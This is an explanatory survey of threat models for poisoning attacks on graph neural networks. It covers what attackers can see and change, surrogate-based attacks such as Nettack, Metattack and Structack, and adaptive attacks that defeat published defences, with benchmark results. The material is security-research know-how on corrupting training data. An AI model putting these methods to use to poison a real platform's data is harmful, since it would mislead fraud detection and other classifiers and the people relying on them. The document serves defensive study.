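# Threat models for poisoning attacks on graph learning: what the attacker can see, change and add

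## Graph learning, poisoning and the parts of a threat model

A poisoning attack on graph learning deliberately changes a graph before a machine-learning model trains on it, so that the trained model makes mistakes. The graph may be a social network, a collection of papers that cite one another, or a record of payments between accounts. The leading models for such data are graph neural networks (GNNs), which classify a node (a person, a paper, an account) from its own attributes and those of the nodes around it. Outsiders supply much of this data, and some are dishonest. Spammers put false information into social networks, and fraudsters manipulate reviews. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) made this point and introduced the attack Nettack. Nettack and Metattack, which followed in 2019, began the study of poisoning against GNNs.

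A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and how much change is allowed. How robust a GNN appears depends on these assumptions, so a measure of an attack's damage means little without them.

### The graph and the classification task

A graph for node classification has three parts, written (A, X, y). The adjacency matrix A records the topology. For N nodes, it has N rows and N columns, with a 1 where two nodes share a link (an edge) and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per attribute. The list y holds each node's class, and most of its entries are unknown to whoever trains the model.

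Take four machine-learning papers. Paper 1 shares a citation link with paper 2, paper 2 with paper 3, and paper 3 with paper 4. The features record whether the words "neuron", "prior" and "data" occur in each paper, and someone has labelled papers 1 and 4 by topic:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad y=\begin{pmatrix}\text{neural networks}\\?\\?\\\text{probabilistic methods}\end{pmatrix}$$

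Both topics come from Cora, a widely used citation graph. *Cora readme* (Grimal, 2012) lists the graph's seven classes as neural networks, rule learning, reinforcement learning, probabilistic methods, theory, genetic algorithms and case-based methods.

The task is to fill in the question marks. Known labels are usually scarce. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 of the 2,708 papers in Cora and 60 of the 19,717 in PubMed, a medical citation graph. But they gave the model the features and links of every paper, labelled or not. They also ignored the direction of citations, so A is symmetric.

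### How a graph convolutional network uses the links

The model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is still the standard victim in poisoning experiments. Its two-layer form is

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\;W^{(1)}\big).$$

Reading from the inside out, multiplying X by the matrix $\hat A$ replaces each node's features with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours. The weight matrix $W^{(0)}$ recombines those sums into a smaller set of learned features, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The second layer repeats the neighbourhood sum and applies $W^{(1)}$, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities, so that $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that node v belongs to class c. Training adjusts the two weight matrices to minimise the loss

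$$L_{\text{train}}=-\sum_{v\in V_L}\ln Z_{v,y_v},$$

where $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the known classes.

The matrix $\hat A$ is A rescaled. Each node is first linked to itself, so that its own features count. The entry for two linked nodes u and v is then $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d_u$ is the number of u's neighbours plus one, so a neighbour contributes less the more links it has.

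Because the formula multiplies by $\hat A$ twice, a prediction depends on everything within two links of the node. In the four-paper example, with the ReLU step left out, paper 2's scores give weight 0.39 to its own features, 0.34 to paper 1's, 0.22 to paper 3's and 0.14 to paper 4's, although papers 2 and 4 share no link. Changing a word in paper 4 therefore changes paper 2's scores. Adding a link between papers 2 and 4 has a larger effect. It nearly doubles paper 4's weight to 0.26 and lowers paper 1's to 0.27, so the two labelled papers, 1 and 4, now influence paper 2's scores about equally.

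This averaging improves accuracy when linked nodes tend to share a class, a tendency known as homophily. It also helps an attacker, who can change a node's prediction without altering that node's own attributes or edges, as Zügner and Günnemann (2019) noted in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. An attacker cannot do this to a classifier that treats each item separately once it has been trained.

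### Poisoning, evasion and the test nodes

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), separates attacks by the stage at which they occur. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples; in evasion, the attacker modifies the samples that an already trained model receives. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, measure both with a single procedure. They train a model on the clean graph, run the attack to change the graph, and apply the trained model to the changed graph to get the evasion result. They then train a new model with the same settings on the changed graph to get the poisoning result.

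Under evasion, the added link between papers 2 and 4 changes only the neighbourhood sums, and the weight matrices stay the same. Under poisoning, paper 4 is also a training example, and its sum now includes more of paper 2's words. This changes the loss, so training produces different weights, which apply to every node in the graph.

In most machine learning, the training data and the test data are separate. A spam filter, for example, learns from old mail and then sorts new mail. Graph experiments commonly use transductive learning, in which the model trains on a graph that already contains the unlabelled nodes it will have to classify, including their features and links but not their labels. An attacker who edits a test node therefore also edits the training data. Zügner and colleagues concluded that evasion attacks, which assume a fixed model, are unrealistic in this setting because the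 owner trains the model on the manipulated graph.

Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found a sharper objection to transductive evasion tests. A defender can store the clean graph during training and use it at test time in place of whatever graph arrives. The attacker then can't change any prediction, so the defence appears perfectly robust without having learned to resist attacks. *EvA* (2025), a study of attacks on edges, also warns of this false sense of robustness. This defence fails against poisoning, where the defender has no clean copy to store. It also fails in inductive learning, where new nodes arrive after training and the model must account for them. Evasion is a sensible threat there, and so is poisoning, since the attacker can still tamper with the training graph.

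### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A poisoning attacker has to anticipate what the victim will learn. Write G for the original graph (A, X, y), G′ for a changed one, and Φ(G) for the set of changed graphs that the threat model permits. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{G'\in\Phi(G)}\;O\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big).$$

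Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights θ, and O is a score of how well the result suits the attacker. The problem has two levels because the victim must find the best weights for each candidate graph G′ by training on it before the attacker can judge the outcome. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) observe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* that one formula can cover both poisoning and evasion. If the right-hand part trains on G instead of G′, the weights no longer depend on the attacker's changes, and the problem becomes evasion.

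O depends on the attacker's aim. For a single target node, Zügner and colleagues define it as the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the original class, which is positive exactly when the prediction has changed. An attack on overall accuracy is harder to score because the attacker does not know the true classes of the test nodes. Zügner and Günnemann propose two substitutes. The attacker can maximise the loss on the labelled nodes, reasoning that a model that fits its training labels badly will probably also do badly on other nodes. Or the attacker can train a model to predict the missing labels and maximise the loss against those predictions.

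Exact solutions are infeasible to compute even on small graphs. A graph of 2,810 nodes has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, each of which the attacker could link or unlink. There are roughly 8 × 10³⁰ ways to choose five of these pairs, and evaluating each choice requires training a model. Edges are also either present or absent, so the attacker can't make the small continuous adjustments that work on image pixels. Practical attacks approximate the solution, often by training a surrogate model that stands in for the victim model and using it to predict which change will do the most damage.

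### The four parts of a threat model

Most of the literature studies two attacker goals. A targeted attacker wants the model to misclassify one or a few chosen nodes. For example, a fraudulent seller may want the model to classify their own node as legitimate. A global attacker wants to raise the misclassification rate, the share of evaluated nodes that the model gets wrong, and usually does not care which wrong class each node receives.

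An attacker's knowledge can cover the graph, the labels and the model. Ngo and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has the model's parameters and the labels, a gray-box attacker as one who has the training data and labels and must train a surrogate model, and a black-box attacker as one who has neither parameters nor labels. Other sources use these terms differently, which can cause confusion. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses "white-box" for full knowledge of the training graph's nodes, edges and features. NIST's gray-box category includes an attacker who knows the model but lacks its training data, which is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning in graph learning.

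Capability is what the attacker can alter. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target node from the attacker nodes, whose features or links the attacker controls. If the target is the only attacker node, the attack is direct. If the target is not an attacker node, it is an influencer attack. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks several accounts to change how another account, outside the fraudster's control, is classified.

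Limits say how far the changes may go. The basic limit is a budget Δ on the number of changes:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta.$$

With 0/1 features, each altered attribute and each added or deleted edge counts as one change. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but the two may not be equally hard for a real attacker. The condition u < v makes each edge count once. Zügner and Günnemann instead count changed entries of the symmetric matrix A, where every edge appears twice, so they allow 2Δ. Many threat models add restrictions intended to keep the changes inconspicuous.

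Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, assume an attacker who wants to lower accuracy, either on chosen nodes or overall. The attacker can see every link, every text and the training labels, but not the victim model's architecture or parameters, and can add or remove edges and rewrite texts. They justify the assumption about knowledge with the example of citation networks, where links, paper contents and topics are public on services such as Google Scholar while the model stays private. This example doesn't justify the assumption that the attacker can change the data, since few people can edit a stranger's reference list.

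### What each action changes

The possible actions alter different parts of (A, X, y):

| Action | A (links) | X (features) | y (classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or delete an edge between u and v | entries uv and vu flip | no change | no change |
| Edit a feature of node u | no change | an entry in row u changes | no change |
| Add a node | gains a row and a column | gains a row | gains an entry, usually unknown |
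| Delete a node | loses a row and a column | loses a row | loses an entry |
| Change a training label | no change | no change | a known entry changes |

Deleting a node also deletes all its edges, and adding a node lets the attacker choose all its features and edges. A budget of five nodes can therefore allow far more change than a budget of five edges. Li and colleagues' defence covers changes to edges, nodes and features, but for node classification, the attacker may not add or delete nodes that belong to the labelled training set.

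Label attacks are always poisoning attacks, because a trained GCN does not take the labels y as input, so changing them can do harm only through training. In contrast, the graph and the features are both inputs to a GNN. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) sorts attacks by these two inputs and finds evasion and poisoning variants for each. Label attacks also have a separate budget. For instance, *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) allows the attacker to alter k training labels.

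### The benchmark graphs

Most of the evidence on poisoning comes from a few small graphs. The sizes below come from Kipf and Welling for the full graphs, and from Zügner and Günnemann for the versions reduced to the largest connected part, in which a path of links joins every pair of nodes.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, full | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
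| Cora-ML, largest part | 2,810 | 7,981 | 2,879 | 7 |
| Citeseer, full | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
| Citeseer, largest part | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed, full | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 |
| PolBlogs, largest part | 1,222 | 16,714 | none | 2 |

All are citation networks except PolBlogs, which links political blogs from the time of the 2004 US election. Datasets with similar or identical names can differ. Cora-ML is a different extract from the Cora collection, with 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges before the cut, according to *Deep Gaussian Embedding of Graphs* (2017). The Citeseer in that paper has 4,230 nodes and 2,701 features. Jin and colleagues count 3,668 edges in the Citeseer they attack, so results from two papers on "Citeseer" may concern different graphs.

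The graphs are also sparse. A node in Cora-ML has 5.68 neighbours on average, so an attacker allowed to change five edges at one node can replace most of a typical node's neighbours.

The features in the citation graphs record words. According to the dataset collection NetSet, each paper in Cora has a row of 1,433 entries, one for each word in a fixed dictionary. An entry is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The rows contain 49,216 ones in total, about 18 per paper, so almost all entries are 0.

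Ngo and colleagues still use Cora, Citeseer and PubMed in their 2026 benchmark, and add a large graph and two graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, in which linked nodes often belong to different classes. Word counts are no longer the only way to build X. Ma and colleagues feed each paper's text to a language model and use the resulting vector of real numbers as the node's features, so rewording a sentence can change a whole row of X. They also include Tape-arxiv23, a newer citation graph, because language models have probably been trained on the text of Cora and PubMed.

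## What the attacker can see: topology, features, labels and the model

An attacker's knowledge has five main parts: the topology, the node features, the training labels, the victim model and any defence built into it. An attacker can have one without the others, and can have some only in part. For example, an attacker may see the links around one account and nothing further away, or may get predictions from a model without seeing its weights. The terms white-box, gray-box and black-box reduce all of this to a single scale, so two attackers described by the same term can know very different things.

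For example, *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) and *Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) both describe their attacks as black-box. The attacker in the first paper has the whole topology but no weights, training labels or predictions. The attacker in the second sees only the nodes near the targets but can query the victim model a limited number of times for its predicted scores, so neither attacker is simply weaker than the other. The term "gray-box" is just as loose. *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for an attacker who knows the settings of the training process but not the original data, which is close to NIST's usage.

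Two other studies mark the extremes. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker see only the links. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker see everything, including how the defence works, and calls attacks that use this information adaptive.

| Attack | Topology | Features | Training labels | Victim model |
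|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack and Metattack, standard setting | all | all | all | nothing |
| Structack | all | none | none | nothing |
| GC-RWCS, the attack by Ma, Ding and Mei | all | which ones matter for the task | none | nothing |
| Cluster Attack | near the targets | near the targets | none | scores, from limited queries |
| Adaptive attacks | all | all | all | everything, including the defence |

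### How a surrogate replaces the victim model

Zügner and colleagues build Nettack's surrogate, its stand-in for the victim model, by removing the ReLU step from a two-layer GCN, which lets the two weight matrices merge into one:

$$Z'=\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2XW).$$

The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker trains the surrogate on the clean graph and the known labels, which gives W.
2. For each permitted change, the attacker computes the target's new margin, the lead of its best wrong class over its original class $c_{\text{old}}$:
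$$\max_{c\neq c_{\text{old}}}[\hat A^2XW]_{v_0c}-[\hat A^2XW]_{v_0c_{\text{old}}}.$$
3. The attacker makes the change that raises the margin most, and repeats step 2 until the budget runs out.
4. The victim trains a different model on the changed graph.

In the four-paper example, suppose the surrogate's weights give "neuron" one point for neural networks, "prior" one point for probabilistic methods and "data" no points. Papers 1 and 2 contain "neuron", while papers 3 and 4 contain "prior". Paper 2 then scores 0.73 for neural networks and 0.36 for probabilistic methods, so its margin, the second score minus the first, is −0.37. Adding a link between papers 2 and 4 raises the margin to −0.09, which doesn't change the prediction. Deleting the link between papers 1 and 2 raises it to 0.09, which changes the surrogate's prediction to probabilistic methods, so the attacker would choose the deletion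 over the addition.

This calculation keeps the weights W fixed, although the victim will learn new weights from the changed graph. Metattack uses almost the same surrogate but also estimates how changing each edge would alter the trained surrogate.

An attack transfers if changes chosen with one model also damage another. To test this, Zügner and colleagues picked target nodes that the surrogate classified correctly. For each target, they allowed as many changes as it had links, plus two. In direct attacks on Cora-ML, the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. For a Column Network, another model that combines information from neighbours, it fell from 84% to 17%. For DeepWalk, which learns from random walks along the links and ignores the features, it fell from 82% to 2%. Transfer was weaker on PolBlogs, where the Column Network classified 47% of the targets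 correctly after the attack.

Even an attacker who knows the victim's architecture usually can't know the random seed used to train it. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that their first attacks on ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaned-up version of the graph during training, worked only if the victim trained with the same seed as their own copy. They solved this by training several copies with different seeds and picking one at random at each step of the attack.

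### Why querying the victim is awkward in poisoning

In an evasion attack, the attacker can query the model instead of using a surrogate. Wang and colleagues' attacker links fake nodes to the targets, tries changing one feature of a fake node, and keeps the change if it moves the model's scores toward the attacker's goal. This works because the model stays fixed between queries.

A poisoning attacker cannot query the poisoned model while planning the attack, because that model does not exist until the victim trains on the changed graph. The attacker may be able to query an older model that the victim already uses, but this measures evasion damage, which can be a poor guide to poisoning damage. Zügner and Günnemann measured both after changing 25% of the edges in Cora-ML. A model trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the changed one. A model trained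 on the changed graph was only 52% accurate, even when it was applied to the clean graph. An attacker who tested these changes by querying the old model would have concluded that they had almost no effect.

An attacker would get accurate feedback only if the victim retrained on every candidate graph. If a platform retrains once a week, the attacker gets one result a week, and other changes to the graph also affect that result. Queries are more useful as a source of labels, since an attacker without the training labels could train a surrogate on the old model's predictions.

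### Seeing only part of the graph

An attacker who can't see the model can use a surrogate instead, but still needs data to train it. To test how much, Zügner and colleagues restricted Nettack to a subgraph around the target. They took the target's neighbours first, then the neighbours' neighbours, and so on until the subgraph reached a chosen share of Cora-ML. They trained the surrogate and selected the changes using only this subgraph, then copied the changes into the full graph and trained a GCN on it.

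Direct attacks still did substantial damage when the attacker could see only 10% of the graph, or about 280 nodes, although an attacker who could see the full graph needed fewer changes. Influencer attackers needed to see about 75% of the graph and make more changes. This is plausibly because a direct attacker only has to find a few nodes of another class to link to the target, and 280 nodes will usually include some. An influencer attacker works through the target's neighbours, where each change has a smaller effect and missing links make that effect harder to estimate.

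The 10% of the network that the attacker saw in this experiment was the most useful 10%, because it contained the nodes nearest the target. The result therefore doesn't cover an attacker who sees a random 10%.

Zügner and Günnemann ran a similar test for global attacks. Their subgraph contained all the labelled nodes, which made up 10% of the graph, plus randomly chosen neighbours until it reached 30% of the nodes. The attacker therefore had all the training labels but lacked most of the topology and features. With a budget of 10%, the attack raised the GCN's misclassification rate from 16.6% to 21.2% on Cora-ML, but only from 28.5% to 28.7% on Citeseer, which is within the margin of error. The Column Network's rate rose from 17.3% to 20.8% on Cora-ML and from 28.3% to 31.4% on Citeseer. An attacker with the full graph and half the budget raised the GCN's rate further, to 24.5% on Cora-ML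 and 34.6% on Citeseer.

Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, studied fraud detection and varied the attacker's knowledge more systematically. Their victim, LinLBP, is an older kind of classifier that passes reputation scores along links. It gives each known fraudster a score of θ, each known honest user −θ and everyone else 0, and computes final scores p from

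$$p=q+(A\odot W)\,p,$$

where q holds the starting scores and $A\odot W$ gives every existing link the same weight w. A user with a negative final score counts as honest. LinLBP has no separate training stage, so each change to the graph immediately affects the scores. The attacker controls fraudulent accounts and wants a high false negative rate, the share of chosen accounts that pass as honest.

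Wang and Gong describe the attacker's knowledge as a triple (parameters, training set, graph). The first two entries are yes or no, and the third is complete or partial. With full knowledge and up to 20 changed edges per account, the attack achieved a false negative rate of 0.99 on Epinions, a network of reviewers who mark each other as trusted. They then removed the three kinds of knowledge in turn:

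- **Parameters.** The attacker guesses θ and w. The guess for θ made little difference. The true w was 0.01, and the rate was still 0.88 when the attacker guessed 0.5.
- **Training set.** The attacker labels some of their own accounts as fraudulent and some other accounts as honest, and uses these as a substitute. As the substitute set grew, the rate approached its full-knowledge level.
- **Graph.** The attacker sees a connected 20% of the honest users as well as all the fraudulent ones. The rate came close to its level with the complete graph.

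When the attacker lacked all three, the results followed similar patterns. However, the 20% figure understates how much of the graph the attacker saw. In Epinions and two of the other graphs, Wang and Gong created the fraudulent accounts by copying every honest user and every link between them. Half of the nodes were fraudulent, so an attacker who knew all of these plus 20% of the honest users saw 60% of the nodes. Wang and Gong report similar patterns on the fourth graph, which is a better test because it is a real Twitter network of 21 million users with only 145,183 known fraudulent accounts.

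Their results also show that transfer depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. On a Facebook graph, changes designed for LinLBP achieved a false negative rate of 0.94 against LinLBP itself and 0.92 against another method that spreads reputation scores by random walks. The rate was 0.71 against DeepWalk and 0.54 against a GCN, whose rate without an attack was 0.05. Nettack, which uses a GCN-like surrogate, was more effective against the GCN than the changes designed for LinLBP.

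### Doing without labels and features

These experiments hide part of the graph but leave the attacker with features or labels for the rest. Zügner and Günnemann instead gave Metattack extra information, the true labels of the test nodes, to use in place of the surrogate's predictions. With 5% of the edges changed, this raised the GCN's misclassification rate on PolBlogs from 22.5% to 25.6%, but lowered it from 24.5% to 21.0% on Cora-ML and from 34.6% to 34.2% on Citeseer, so the extra labels gave no consistent advantage. They were also of little use without a good way to choose edges. DICE, which uses all the true labels to delete random links within classes and add random links between them, raised the rate on Cora-ML only from 16.6% to 18.0%.

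Structack uses neither features nor labels. Hussain and colleagues derived its rule from the weight $1/\sqrt{d_ud_w}$ that a GCN gives to a link between nodes u and w. Without the ReLU steps, the same factor scales a neighbour's influence after several layers, so links between nodes with few neighbours have the most effect. They also reasoned that nodes far apart in the graph usually belong to different communities, and therefore often to different classes. An attacker who wants to link different classes can use distance in place of labels.

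To add k edges, Structack ranks all nodes by centrality, a measure of how well connected a node is. It splits the 2k least central nodes into the k lowest and the k next lowest. It then pairs each node in one group with a node in the other to minimize the pairs' total similarity, and adds an edge between the nodes in each pair. Similarity depends only on the graph's existing edges, for example on how many short paths join two nodes.

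Hussain and colleagues compared several versions of this rule with attacks that use more information. The table gives a GCN's accuracy, in per cent, after each attack, with a budget of 5% of the edges. The Structack column shows the version that combines PageRank centrality with Katz similarity, which counts paths and gives short ones more weight. PGD uses the model's parameters, the features and the training labels.

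| Graph | No attack | Random links | Structack | Metattack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.9 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 69.2 | 63.8 |
| Cora | 83.4 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Cora-ML | 85.1 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| PolBlogs | 94.7 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 83.3 |

On Cora-ML and PolBlogs, Structack did about as much damage as Metattack. PolBlogs has no real features, so Metattack's main advantage there was the training labels. On Cora, Structack was slightly weaker than the informed attacks, and on Citeseer it had almost no effect. Citeseer was also the graph where a GCN withstood Metattack when the attacker had only a 30% subgraph. An attacker on Citeseer therefore seems to need more than the topology or a fragment of the data.

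Structack also runs quickly. On PubMed, its fastest version took under two minutes, while Metattack had not finished after three weeks. But Hussain and colleagues restrict only what the attacker sees. Their attacker can still link any two nodes in the graph, which they acknowledge may not be possible in practice.

Ma, Ding and Mei restrict both. They argue that someone attacking a social network usually controls a few bots and cannot alter celebrity accounts. Their attacker can edit the features of only 1% of nodes, and none of these may be among the best-connected 10% (or 30%, in a stricter version). The attacker chooses nodes with an importance score,

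$$I_i=\sum_{j}[M^L]_{ji},$$

where M describes a random walk that either stays at a node or moves to one of its neighbours, with equal probability for each option. The score adds up the chances that a walk of L steps from each node j ends at node i, so a high score means that i can influence many predictions. In the full attack, GC-RWCS, the attacker skips the neighbours of nodes already chosen and looks for nodes that influence different parts of the graph.

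Under the 10% rule, this attack reduced a two-layer GCN's accuracy from 85.6% to 78.5% on Cora and from 75.1% to 65.1% on Citeseer. On Cora, choosing the permitted nodes with the most links worked about as well, reducing accuracy to 78.2%. One seven-layer model, in which each edit can reach more nodes, fell much further, from 86.2% to 52.7% on Cora. The attacker did not need to know the number of layers, since Ma, Ding and Mei used L = 4 throughout.

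These results are about evasion rather than poisoning, because Ma, Ding and Mei trained the models on clean data and then changed the features. The experiment does not measure what the same edits would do during training. The researchers also used the model's gradients to decide which 2% of the features to change and in which direction, as a stand-in for an attacker's general knowledge of the subject. They consider this realistic because they averaged the gradients over all nodes, but they did not test an attacker who had to choose the features without gradients.

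### Graphs that the attacker sees through noise

Recent work on privacy also considers attackers who see a distorted version of the topology. Under local differential privacy, users add random noise to their own data before sending it to a central server, so the server never holds the true graph. Even an attacker with all the server's data may therefore not know who is linked to whom.

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) describes several levels of partial knowledge an attacker may have. At the lowest level, the attacker knows only the noisy reports of the accounts they control. At the next, they also see the noisy reports of honest users linked to those accounts. In some protocols, the attacker has the true links of the controlled accounts and a noisy version of the whole graph, which they use in place of the parts they cannot see.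 The system under attack counts triangles (groups of three users who are all linked to one another) and does not train a GNN, but the same levels could describe an attacker in graph learning.

In *Devil's Hand* (2025), the attacker adds fake users and knows the noise settings, which are public. The attacker can choose all of a fake user's data but can attach only one malicious link to each target. *Trust-But-Verify* (2026) considers a similar attacker who doesn't know the topology and gets no feedback from the model. This attacker can't compute the centrality scores that Structack relies on, and has to design the fake users' features and links from general assumptions about how GNNs behave.

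### Knowing the defence

In many tests of defences, the attacker does not know that a defence exists. Researchers often generate a poisoned graph by attacking an ordinary GCN, train the defended model on it, and report how much accuracy remains. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 proposed defences and found that almost none had been tested against an attack designed for it. They then selected seven popular defences, before running any experiments, and built adaptive attacks against them.

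Some of the attacks were simple. Jaccard-GCN deletes links between nodes whose features have little in common, on the assumption that attackers tend to link dissimilar nodes. An attacker who knows this can restrict the attack to links that the filter will keep. Mujkanovic and colleagues built a first working version of this attack in about half an hour.

Attacking SVD-GCN took about three days. This defence replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its strongest patterns. This removes most of the changes that Nettack makes. The researchers estimated how well each possible edge would survive the simplification and directed the attack towards those that would. Many of the resulting edges led to nodes that already had many links. With a budget of 2% of the edges, the attack brought the defended model's accuracy on Cora-ML below 24%.

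Across the seven defences, adaptive attacks reduced measured robustness by about 40% on average compared with attacks designed for a plain GCN. Robustness here is an area under a curve, so this is not a drop of 40 percentage points in accuracy. For targeted attacks, the curve plots the share of targets still classified correctly against the attacker's budget. For global attacks, it plots accuracy against budget, and only the area above the accuracy of a model that ignores links counts, because below that accuracy the defender would do better to discard the graph. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under the strongest global attacks.

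The comparison covers both poisoning and evasion, but the evidence for targeted poisoning is less direct because Mujkanovic and colleagues designed those changes as evasion attacks and then trained new models on the altered graphs. An attack that accounted for training might do more damage.

Attacks designed for one defence sometimes worked well against another, particularly those designed for ProGNN. The researchers therefore published their changed graphs as a quick test for new defences. A defence that fails on these graphs is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the most effective attack against a model was the one designed for it. Testing SVD-GCN only on graphs made for other defences, for example, would have missed much of its weakness.

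### Whether to assume full knowledge

The main argument for assuming full knowledge is that it gives a better estimate of the worst case. If an attack reduces accuracy to 60%, the model's worst-case accuracy is at most 60%, and stronger attacks bring that estimate closer to the truth. Mujkanovic and colleagues add that a model that withstands a fully informed attacker is less likely to have weaknesses that a real attacker could use. Secrecy is also hard to guarantee. Wang and Gong mention insiders, who might know the parameters, the training set and the whole graph, and outsiders who collect part of a social network with a web crawler.

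The main argument against assuming full knowledge is that this worst case may be very unlikely. A full-knowledge test shows that a damaging change exists, but not that an outsider could find it. This matters most for influencer attacks, which required knowledge of three-quarters of the graph in Nettack's test, and for graphs like Citeseer, where less informed global attacks barely affected a GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that non-adaptive attacks are relevant to security because real attackers rarely know everything about the model and data. A defence that fails against an adaptive attack may still be worth using if it stops the attackers a system is likely to face, although its designers would have to justify their assumptions about those attackers.

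Researchers can also miss the worst case when they give the attacker full knowledge, because attack methods are approximate. Additional information sometimes leads to a weaker attack. Metattack did less damage to a GCN on Cora-ML when it had the true test labels, and on PolBlogs, Structack did more damage with the links alone than PGD did with the model's parameters. A test with a single white-box attack can therefore exaggerate the risk from outsiders and still underestimate the worst case. To reduce this underestimation, Mujkanovic and colleagues ran several attacks at each budget, including some designed for other models, and kept the most damaging result.

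## Adding and deleting edges between existing nodes

An attacker who knows the whole graph may still be able to change only a few of its edges, so a threat model for edge attacks has to state which pairs of nodes the attacker may connect or disconnect. In some experiments, this restriction matters more than the quality of the attack algorithm.

### Which pairs the attacker may change

Zügner and colleagues define the permission with a set of attacker nodes, written $\mathcal A$. An entry of the adjacency matrix may change only if at least one of its two nodes belongs to this set:

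$$A'_{uv}\neq A_{uv}\;\Rightarrow\;u\in\mathcal A\ \text{ or }\ v\in\mathcal A.$$

The target is the only attacker node in a direct attack and is excluded from the attacker nodes in an influencer attack. Many later studies, including the one that introduced Metattack, drop the rule that every changed edge must involve an attacker node, and let the attacker add or delete an edge between any two nodes. On Cora-ML, the attacker can choose from 2,809 node pairs with one attacker node, 14,035 with five, and about 3.9 million without the rule.

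The rule requires the attacker to control only one end of a link, so they can link a hijacked account to any stranger, whether or not the stranger agrees. They can also add or delete a link between an attacker node and the target, so an influencer attack can change the target's own links even though the attacker doesn't control the target. A stricter rule would allow changes only to links that don't involve the target.

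### How many changes it takes to flip one prediction

Suppose a model scores a target by averaging over the target and its d neighbours, and a positive average means the original class. The target and all its neighbours score +1. The attacker adds k neighbours that score −1 each, so the average becomes

$$\frac{1+d-k}{1+d+k}.$$

This is zero when k = d + 1, so flipping the sign takes d + 2 additions. A node with six neighbours, close to the average in Cora-ML, needs eight additions, while a node with 100 neighbours needs 102.

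Deleting the edge to a neighbour that scores +1 lowers the numerator by one, just as adding an edge to a node that scores −1 does. Any mixture of the two therefore takes d + 2 changes. Deletions alone never succeed here, because the target's own +1 remains after the edges to all its neighbours are deleted.

Real attackers can often succeed with fewer additions because they can choose neighbours with strongly negative scores. If each added node scores −3, the target with six neighbours needs only three additions. Attackers also benefit because the GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few links. Suppose all scores are again +1 or −1, the six original neighbours have six links each, and each added neighbour had only one link before the attack. With the GCN's weights, five additions are enough.

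The example also omits a second averaging step, which would include the added neighbour's own neighbours, and training, which would change the scores themselves.

### Nettack: attacking one target

Nettack repeatedly scores every permitted change and makes the best one, which is practical because scoring each edge takes little computation. The surrogate's output for the target is one row of $\hat A^2$ multiplied by XW, and XW stays the same when only edges change. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time after a flip, so the attacker never has to recompute the whole matrix. For edge changes, the running time grows in proportion to the budget, the number of attacker nodes, the size of the graph and the number of nodes within two links of the target. The attacker also discards any flip that would noticeably alter the graph's distribution of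 link counts.

The search is greedy, taking the best single change at each step, so it can miss two changes that work well only together. But it computes the exact effect of each flip on the surrogate. Another method takes less computation by using the gradient, which estimates the effect of changing an edge by a tiny fraction. In some cases, the gradient had the wrong sign for a complete flip.

The experiments covered 40 targets in each of five random splits of the data. For each target, the attacker could make as many changes as the target had links, plus two. In influencer attacks, the attacker controlled five randomly chosen nodes from the target's neighbourhood. The table shows the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly after training on the changed graph.

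| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient method, direct | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links to other classes, direct | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
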